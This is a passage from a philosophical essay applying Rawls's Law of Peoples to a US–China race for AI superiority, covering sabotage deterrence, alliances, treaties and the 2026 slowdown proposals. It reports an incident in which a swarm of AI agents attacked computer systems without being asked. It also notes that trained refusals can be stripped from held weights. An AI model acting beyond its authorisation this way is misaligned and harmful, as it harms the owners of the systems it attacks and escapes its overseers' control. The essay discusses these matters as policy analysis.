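But some arms races come from real aggression rather than misunderstanding. Nazi Germany armed for conquest in the 1930s, and Britain's slowness to rearm did not dissuade it. If the Chinese government has similar aims, American restraint will not dissuade it either. The United States cannot be sure whether China is aggressive or frightened, so the best measures are those that make sense in either case. Secure networks would protect the United States against an aggressive China without alarming a frightened one. Trying to make China defenceless might stop an aggressive government, but it would give a frightened one a good reason to fight.

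### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make it self-defeating. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions only for the sake of argument.

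Seeking decisive superiority raises the risk of war. If China's leaders know that American superintelligence would leave them at America's mercy, they have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. They might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons. Seeking such superiority also raises the risk of losing control of the AI. Rivals would keep up unless the AI improved extremely fast, and such fast improvement leaves the least time to make it safe. Losing control would also be most dangerous with an AI that could defeat every army. Finally, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

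Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without provoking a Chinese attack, and find a problem with each. China might not understand how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to. The United States might keep its project secret, but that would be very difficult with data centres of the size it would need. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close, and nobody would have time to spare for safety. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants a comfortable lead so that the United States has time to be careful, because a larger lead would give China a stronger reason to attack.

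Advocates often reply that racing is still the rational choice, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma* instead, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. To illustrate, they give both countries 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if

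10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*),

which means that *q* has to be more than one in nine. On these numbers, a country needs only a little trust in its rival, and inspections can be far from perfect.

However, the result depends heavily on the 0 assigned to being at a rival's mercy, which Katzke and Futerman assume governments regard as the worst possible outcome. If we replace the 0 with −100 and keep the other numbers the same, a country should hold back only if it is about 93 percent sure that its rival will. Mutual restraint is still the best outcome for both, but it now requires very good inspections.

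Roussel and colleagues find something similar with a more detailed model. It includes the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of superintelligence, and the uncertainty about who could build it. If both countries fear losing control enough, both choose to pause. If they are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear a catastrophe, the only stable outcome is a race. In other cases, the leader prefers to pause but the follower keeps going to overtake it, so American restraint would not always be enough.

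The model shows what governments would have to believe for a pause to hold, but not whether they believe it. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Evidence about the Chinese government's fears would be more useful. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

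The other replies to Katzke and Futerman have mixed success. Rendall and colleagues think China might not attack, because politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and bombing a nuclear power over a research project would be extremely risky. This makes a race less dangerous than Katzke and Futerman suggest, but governments that dismiss superintelligence are also less likely to race for it. Aschenbrenner hopes that a lead would give the government time to work on safety, but that depends on the government using it that way. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

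Verification is a bigger problem. Inspectors can find huge data centres, but Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would be harder if companies could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore only delay a race.

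The argument does not prove that cooperation will work. But Rawls requires policies towards outlaw states to be both morally permissible and likely to succeed, and a bid for decisive superiority looks doubtful on both counts. A modest lead is much easier to defend on these grounds, because it gives China far less reason to risk a war.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

Another way to stop a rival from gaining decisive superiority is to sabotage its project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of such sabotage to deter states from seeking AI dominance. If a state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would start with secret cyberattacks and go as far as strikes on data centres if nothing else worked. Because states would expect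 this response, none would make the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this system "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The proposal has some merit on Rawls's terms, because it aims to prevent any country, including the United States, from dominating the rest. It would produce what Aron called peace by impotence, which is less than Rawls hopes for but better than the rule of one country. It also fits poorly with an American race for supremacy, since it gives China the same licence to sabotage American projects.

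However, Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a determined project, and bombing data centres in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. They add that governments have sometimes accepted that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike on the Soviet missiles. He ended the crisis partly by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, so even that example shows the value of negotiating first.

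Rawls would not consider a rival's growing power enough to justify an attack. His test on pages 90–91 requires expansionist policies that already endanger others. It doesn't require an attack to be imminent, so it leaves some room to act early against a government clearly preparing for conquest, but not against a country merely because its AI might one day make conquest possible. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad before it could begin to operate. The UN Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, and Iraq started a larger weapons programme in secret. An AI laboratory would be an even less certain target, because it could be working on weapons, medicines or both.

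Allen Buchanan, one of Rawls's critics, and the political scientist Robert Keohane suggested how governments might decide such cases in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). They thought preventive attacks could be right, but only if governments had to answer for them before and afterwards. A government would first present its evidence to the Security Council. If the Council did not act, the government could turn to a coalition of democracies. Impartial investigators would later check whether the danger had been real, and a government that was wrong would face penalties.

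This proposal is closer to Rawls's view than a rule that lets each country decide for itself. As Roberts points out, Rawls does not make any state the sole judge of when it may use force. But a coalition of democracies would leave out decent peoples, and in an AI race it would consist largely of America's allies. No one could enforce the penalties against a country that already had decisive superiority.

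### Supreme emergency

Some advocates may accept these limits but reply that the danger is too great for ordinary rules to apply. Rawls allows one such exception, which he calls the supreme emergency exemption (§14.3, pp. 98–99). He took the name from Walzer, who took it from Winston Churchill. It permits a country to attack civilians deliberately when nothing else can prevent a catastrophe.

Rawls thinks Britain could arguably justify bombing German cities while it stood alone. That period lasted from the fall of France in June 1940 at least until the Soviet Union had beaten off the first German assault in 1941, and perhaps until the Battle of Stalingrad ended in February 1943. The bombing of Dresden in 1945 came far too late to be justified this way. Rawls holds that Germany could not be allowed to win because Nazism threatened civilised life everywhere with incalculable evil and because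 the future of constitutional democracy was at stake.

Roberts notices that neither reason is about Britain's own survival. Walzer requires the danger to be imminent and of an unusually horrible kind, but he is inclined to think a threat to a single nation can be enough. Rawls apparently requires a threat to well-ordered societies in general. On his view, a country facing destruction while the others were safe might have to accept destruction rather than bomb an enemy's cities.

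The fear behind the AI race fits Rawls's reasons for the supreme emergency exemption well. A permanent tyranny with unbeatable AI would threaten constitutional democracy everywhere, not just in the United States. The absence of war is not enough to dismiss the comparison. Walzer argued that nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency a permanent condition, and he reluctantly accepted the threat to destroy cities as a way to cope with it. But he also thought that governments had a duty to look for a way out.

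Even so, the exemption does not cover a race for AI superiority. Britain had to be sure that its bombing would do substantial good, and "a doubtful marginal gain" was not enough (p. 98). The benefits of racing are much less certain than this standard requires. Britain also had no other way to break Germany's power, whereas the United States can still strengthen its defences and negotiate. Rawls writes that Hitler recognised no possibility of a political relationship with his enemies (p. 99). The Chinese government brutally represses its own people, but it trades and holds talks with its rivals.

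The supreme emergency exemption is narrow and temporary. It suspends the protection of enemy civilians from attack but leaves other rules in force, such as the ban on torturing prisoners (p. 98, n. 17). Britain could no longer claim it once the Soviet Union could hold its ground, but a country with decisive AI superiority could keep its power long after the danger had passed. If a rival were about to gain such superiority and clearly meant to use it for conquest, someone might invoke the exemption to defend a particular desperate act, but it would not justify years of preparation to dominate everyone.

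### Bystanders and their own right of self-defence

Churchill used the phrase "supreme emergency" in December 1939, when he wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to stop iron ore shipments to Germany. He argued that "small nations must not tie our hands" when Britain was fighting for their rights and freedom. Walzer rejected this argument because Britain was not yet in an emergency that could excuse violating Norway's neutrality. However good Britain's cause was, Norway had done nothing to lose its rights.

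Countries that take no part in an AI race are in a position similar to Norway's. If China is an outlaw state, the United States may do things to defend itself against China that it may not do to Kazanistan. According to Roberts, Rawls denies outlaw states a right to self-defence, so a Chinese government that started a war could not complain that its opponents were too strong. Kazanistan could make that complaint because it has not started a war.

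An advocate might answer that the United States would aim only to stop China, and that its power over Kazanistan and everyone else would be a side effect. This reasoning resembles the Catholic doctrine of double effect, which Rawls discusses (pp. 104–105). The doctrine forbids killing civilians deliberately but permits their deaths as an unintended result of attacking a military target.

Walzer thought that good intentions were not enough in war. Soldiers must also try to reduce the harm to civilians, even at some risk to themselves. Applied to AI, his rule would require the United States to stop at the smallest lead that could hold China back. It would also require the United States to help bystanders defend themselves, for example by giving them AI that protects their networks, even though this would make them harder to control. A government that refused to do this could hardly claim that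 it did not want power over bystanders. If it wanted decisive superiority for its own sake, it would intend to have that power.

Bystanders may also protect themselves. Decent peoples have the same right to fight in self-defence as liberal ones, because they too have "something worth defending" (p. 92). Kazanistan has to meet the same test as the United States, so it may not attack the leading country merely for being ahead. But it may build its own AI, refuse the leader's systems and form alliances, perhaps with China. It might even have a right to go to war if the leader became an outlaw state by threatening to bomb Kazanistan's data centres.

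An American attack might also give China a right of self-defence that it would otherwise lack. Roberts suggests that when one outlaw state attacks another, well-ordered peoples might regard the victim as rightfully defending its citizens. The United States would be the attacking outlaw state if it went to war with China only to preserve its supremacy.

Kazanistan's right to defend itself would be of little use once the leading state had decisive superiority, so Kazanistan would have to use it earlier, while that state's intentions were still unclear. Advocates of the race say that the United States cannot safely wait for proof of what China intends, and Kazanistan could make the same argument about the United States.

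## Terms on which a lead could respect other peoples

A decent people like Kazanistan would rather agree on terms with a leading country than arm against it. If the United States keeps an ordinary lead in AI, or needs a modest one to defend itself against an outlaw state, it could respect peoples that threaten nobody by admitting them to its alliance, limiting by treaty how it uses AI, sharing control of its strongest models, or sharing the benefits. Other peoples can rely on these offers only while they have some way to enforce them.

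### Who belongs in the alliance

Rawls's alliances unite well-ordered peoples (§13.3, p. 93), so Kazanistan could join one. A coalition of democracies, like the one Amodei first proposed, would exclude it. The coalition's members would decide who may buy chips, which governments are dangerous and when the danger has passed. Kazanistan would be subject to those decisions but have no part in making them, which is hard to reconcile with Rawls's third principle, that peoples are parties to the agreements that bind them.

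The case for the narrower coalition is serious. Elections, a free press and independent courts help allies notice when a government breaks its word. Kazanistan's officials may be sincere, but foreigners can't learn of their failings from an opposition press. Models are also easy to steal, because their weights, the numbers learned in training, fit on a few hard drives. Every extra government with a copy gives spies another target. Many democracies already share intelligence and military planning, so they could start at once, while a wider alliance might argue about its rules for years.

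These are good reasons to be careful with secrets, but democracy is a rough guide to who can keep them. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, worked on it as a member of the British team. The United States already trusts the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, with large numbers of advanced chips. An alliance could instead consider whether a government guards the technology and admits inspectors, and Kazanistan might well meet that standard. Members also don't all need copies of a model to vote on its use. The International Atomic Energy Agency has about 180 member countries, and it doesn't give them bomb designs.

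Rawls allows alliances that exclude some well-ordered peoples. Democracies wrong no one by keeping some secrets among themselves, as members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance do. But if they want to make rules for everyone, they need the agreement of decent peoples too.

### Limits on use

The leading country could promise in a treaty never to use AI to sabotage other countries' infrastructure, spy on their governments for bargaining advantage or manipulate their politics. This promise follows Rawls's principle of non-intervention, and his second principle, that peoples must keep their treaties, makes it binding. An honest leader would give up little by making it, since it could keep its models and the income from them.

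However, limits on use are hard to check, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether it runs hospital software or cyberattacks. A country whose power grid fails may never learn whether the cause was an attack that broke the treaty.

Vague promises also tend to favour the strong. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All five still have their weapons. Inspectors can tell whether Japan is building a bomb, but nobody can prove that a negotiation lacks good faith. An AI treaty would protect Kazanistan better if the leader's duties were at least as specific as everyone else's.

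### Joint control and an international project

Another way to limit the leader is to require other countries' consent for some decisions. From 1959 to 1963 American nuclear missiles stood in eastern England under a "dual key" arrangement. An American officer and a British officer each had to turn a key, so neither government could launch them alone. Governments could do something similar with AI by encrypting a model's weights and dividing the key among several countries.

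In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought propose a precedent for sharing an entire project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The United States led the West in communications satellites in 1964, but it helped to found Intelsat, an international organisation that would own the global network. The United States began with about 61 percent of the votes. From 1973 no member could cast more than 40 percent, and countries paid and voted roughly in proportion to their use of the system. Rawls accepts this kind of inequality inside shared organisations. Intelsat also admitted countries whatever their form of government, so Rawls's imagined Kazanistan could have joined.

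But nobody could use telephone satellites to conquer a country, so the United States risked little when it let other members outvote it. An international AI project would also need a host country. Egypt took over the Suez Canal Company in 1956 although most of its shareholders were British and French, and a government could seize a data centre on its territory just as easily. Dividing the key would help only if the host had no secret copy of the model and could not quickly train another.

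Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, want nobody to build it for now. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the computing power used to train models, monitors large collections of chips and restricts some research. This would protect Kazanistan from a decisive lead better than any promise about use, because inspectors can find large data centres more easily than they can check what the computers are doing. It would also delay medicines and restrict what scientists may study, which a liberal people should be reluctant to accept. And if Washington and Beijing wrote the rules alone, other peoples would again live under an agreement they did not make.

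### Benefits without political conditions

A leading state could share AI's benefits without sharing control of it. Rawls objects to rewarding decent peoples for liberal reforms, which implies that the state should offer AI to every people in good standing on terms that concern only safety and human rights. Decent peoples would then get the same offer as liberal ones, in keeping with Rawls's third principle, that peoples are equal. Their shares need not be equal, since Rawls allows some peoples to be richer than others.

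An unconditional gift can still create dependence. The United States lets the whole world use GPS for free and asks for no political support in return, but until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The European Union built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly to avoid relying on a signal that the American military controls. Kazanistan could hardly afford to build its own version of the best AI.

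Another people would be safer with models that it can run on its own computers, because the leading state could not switch them off. But sharing the newest models this way would also put them in the hands of thieves and terrorists, so a careful leading state would share older ones, which might be useless against an attack by a newer model. It should therefore first share tools that find and repair software flaws. Rawls also expects peoples to agree on mutual assistance in times of famine and drought (p. 38). By the same reasoning, they could promise to help any member whose hospitals or power stations were attacked by AI.

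### Helping burdened societies

Under the eighth principle, burdened societies have a stronger claim, because they lack the political traditions, skills or technology they need to become well-ordered (p. 106). Rawls offers three guidelines for assisting them (§15, pp. 106–111). A society need not be rich to be well-ordered, so assistance does not have to make it rich. Money alone will not change a political culture, though it is often essential. Assistance should leave a society able to manage its own affairs, so it must not be paternalistic.

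Rawls supports the second guideline with the economist Amartya Sen's research on famines. Sen found that some of the worst famines occurred without a large fall in food production, and Rawls blames governments that failed to get food to their people (p. 109). AI can forecast a drought, but a government that doesn't care whether a province starves will ignore the forecast.

AI could do more where a government is willing but short of doctors, teachers or tax inspectors. But if its ministries came to rely on a foreign model for every decision, officials might never learn to govern without it, and the assistance would fail by Rawls's standard. The donor should train local staff to run the system and plan from the start to hand it over. In January 2025 the United States suspended most of its foreign aid for reasons unrelated to the patients who depended on it, and HIV clinics in several African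 countries soon closed or cut their services.

The duty of assistance ends once a society has working liberal or decent institutions, even if it is still poor (pp. 111, 119). Rawls describes its purpose as helping burdened societies to "determine the path of their own future for themselves" (p. 118). Doing so may require more technology than it did in 1999. A country that cannot protect its voter rolls or power grid from AI-assisted attacks does not fully determine its own future, however good its courts are. It seems better to protect poor but well-ordered peoples through mutual assistance, which has no cut-off, than to extend the duty of assistance for as long as attackers keep improving. Rawls would probably resist such an extension, because he wanted the duty to have a definite end.

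### Reasons that other peoples could accept

Peoples should give one another public reasons that appeal to the Law of Peoples, rather than to a religion or philosophy that the others may not share (§6.2, pp. 55–57). Rawls makes this a moral duty, not a legal one, because enforcing it by law would violate freedom of speech.

We can test a reason by changing the names of the countries. If Washington says that it must lead because it can't trust anyone else with powerful AI, Beijing can say the same, and so can Kazanistan. If Washington says that it is withholding a model because the model can design a virus, and shows its evidence, any country could accept that reason from any other, and Americans would probably accept it from China.

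A government can still give good reasons insincerely, or refuse to show its evidence because that would expose its spies. Even an honest exchange may not change the outcome. In February 2003 the United States presented its evidence of Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council. The evidence, much of which later proved false, did not persuade France or Germany, but the invasion went ahead in March. Giving reasons publicly helped other governments justify refusing to take part, but it did not protect Iraq.

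### How a powerful country could make its promises credible

In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that English kings before 1688 had trouble borrowing because they could refuse to repay, which gave lenders good reason to doubt their promises. After Parliament gained control of the finances, the Crown could no longer break its promises alone. On this account, lenders therefore trusted the government far more, and its debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years.

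G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist, argued in *After Victory* (2001) that the United States limited its own power after 1945 by joining institutions such as NATO, partly to reassure weaker allies. A leading country accepts such limits because it needs willing partners. It also expects its advantage to shrink and wants rules that will still protect it when that happens. A country with decisive AI superiority might not expect to need partners or to lose its advantage.

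The less a leader needs other countries, the less self-interest gives it reason to keep its promises to them. Suppose it could gain 30 by breaking a promise, and other countries would respond by withdrawing cooperation worth 5 a year for ten years. It would lose 50, so even a selfish leader would keep its word. If it needed the others so little that it would lose only 1 a year, it would lose 10 in total and come out 20 ahead by breaking the promise. A people in Rawls's sense would not calculate like this, but Kazanistan cannot be sure that it is dealing with one, or that the next government will be as honourable.

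Congress could write the limits into a statute and let foreign governments sue, but a later Congress could repeal the statute. The United States could also leave a treaty, as it did in 2002 when it withdrew from its 1972 missile-defence treaty with the Soviet Union after giving the required six months' notice. Developers could train AI systems to refuse orders that violate a treaty and let foreign experts test the systems, but whoever holds the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

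Other countries are best protected if they keep something the leader needs. Today the United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips. Moving chip production to Arizona makes the supply less vulnerable to a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but it also removes one of the few ways foreigners could penalise the United States for breaking a promise. Ukraine shows the risk of giving up leverage and relying on a stronger country's word. It gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

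None of these protections would last long once a state had decisive superiority, so a leading state that wants others to believe its promises has to stop short of it.

### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

In 2026, AI companies began to discuss stopping, or at least slowing, AI development. Anthropic said in June that it would be good for the world to have that option, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would stop only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms and each could verify that the others had. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic thought this would probably take something like the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

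In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why they turned to the government. Many people in the industry thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no company could slow down by itself without risking falling behind its competitors.

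Amodei went further in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
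2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

One objection to slowing down is that it would help China. Amodei therefore says any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have (quoted in Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). Otherwise, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily. He would protect the lead by withholding chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models.

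This limit leaves little time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. The rest of the time would have to come from export controls that set China back further or from China's agreement to slow down too. He expects an agreement, the third step, to be difficult, but it matters more than its place in the list suggests because only an agreement would slow the whole race.

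Shultz complains that Amodei's language makes an agreement harder to reach and implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. Discussing a possible ban on AI-designed biological weapons, Amodei told an interviewer that "even the Chinese" would not want them. His fear that China's AI could dominate democracies is also only partly a public reason by the test of changing the names. China could say the same about American AI, and Kazanistan, which is not a democracy, would wonder whether anyone would mind if it were dominated. The United States, China and Kazanistan could all accept the broader reason that no country's AI should be able to overpower the rest.

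Other heads of AI companies promised little, though Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that the man calling for a slowdown runs the company that is winning. OpenAI had said in June that democratic governments should make the rules, which answers the worry about self-regulation but still leaves out decent peoples.

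On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala 2026), it is voluntary and creates no binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord may make individual companies more careful, but it is nearly the opposite of an agreed slowdown.

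By November Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. His third step now names China and combines coordination on safety with "holding the line on export controls". According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he said in December that a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted it would last.

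### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have acted, though more cautiously than Amodei hoped. At a summit in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

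Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's announcement that they agreed there that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke both of "any military decisions" and of "major military actions", so it is unclear whether the agreement covers smaller operations.

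The agreement makes an accidental war less likely, which would benefit other peoples as much as the two parties. It does nothing to prevent domination, because a country can overpower its neighbours even with a human approving each step. Bessent said that the competition for supremacy would not affect the agreement and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The United States had tightened its chip controls on the Monday before the meeting, so export controls evidently don't rule out every agreement with China, though an agreement on slowing down would require much more of both sides.

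Trump was less accommodating at APEC, where he told other leaders that the United States opposed any robust regulation of AI and "won't allow that to happen", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Americans may decide how AI is regulated in their own country, but if he meant regulation everywhere, he was claiming a veto over other peoples' laws, which Rawls's first principle rules out.

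Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He also urged countries to keep technology development open, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026). This sounds more like an offer to equals, but openness also suits a country that cannot buy the best chips. Each president's proposal roughly fits his country's place in the race. Representatives in the second original position would not know their country's place, so they would have to consider what they would want if it were behind both the United States and China.

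Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that the two governments will probably have to settle their tariff cuts and truce there, but mentions no plans to discuss limits on AI.
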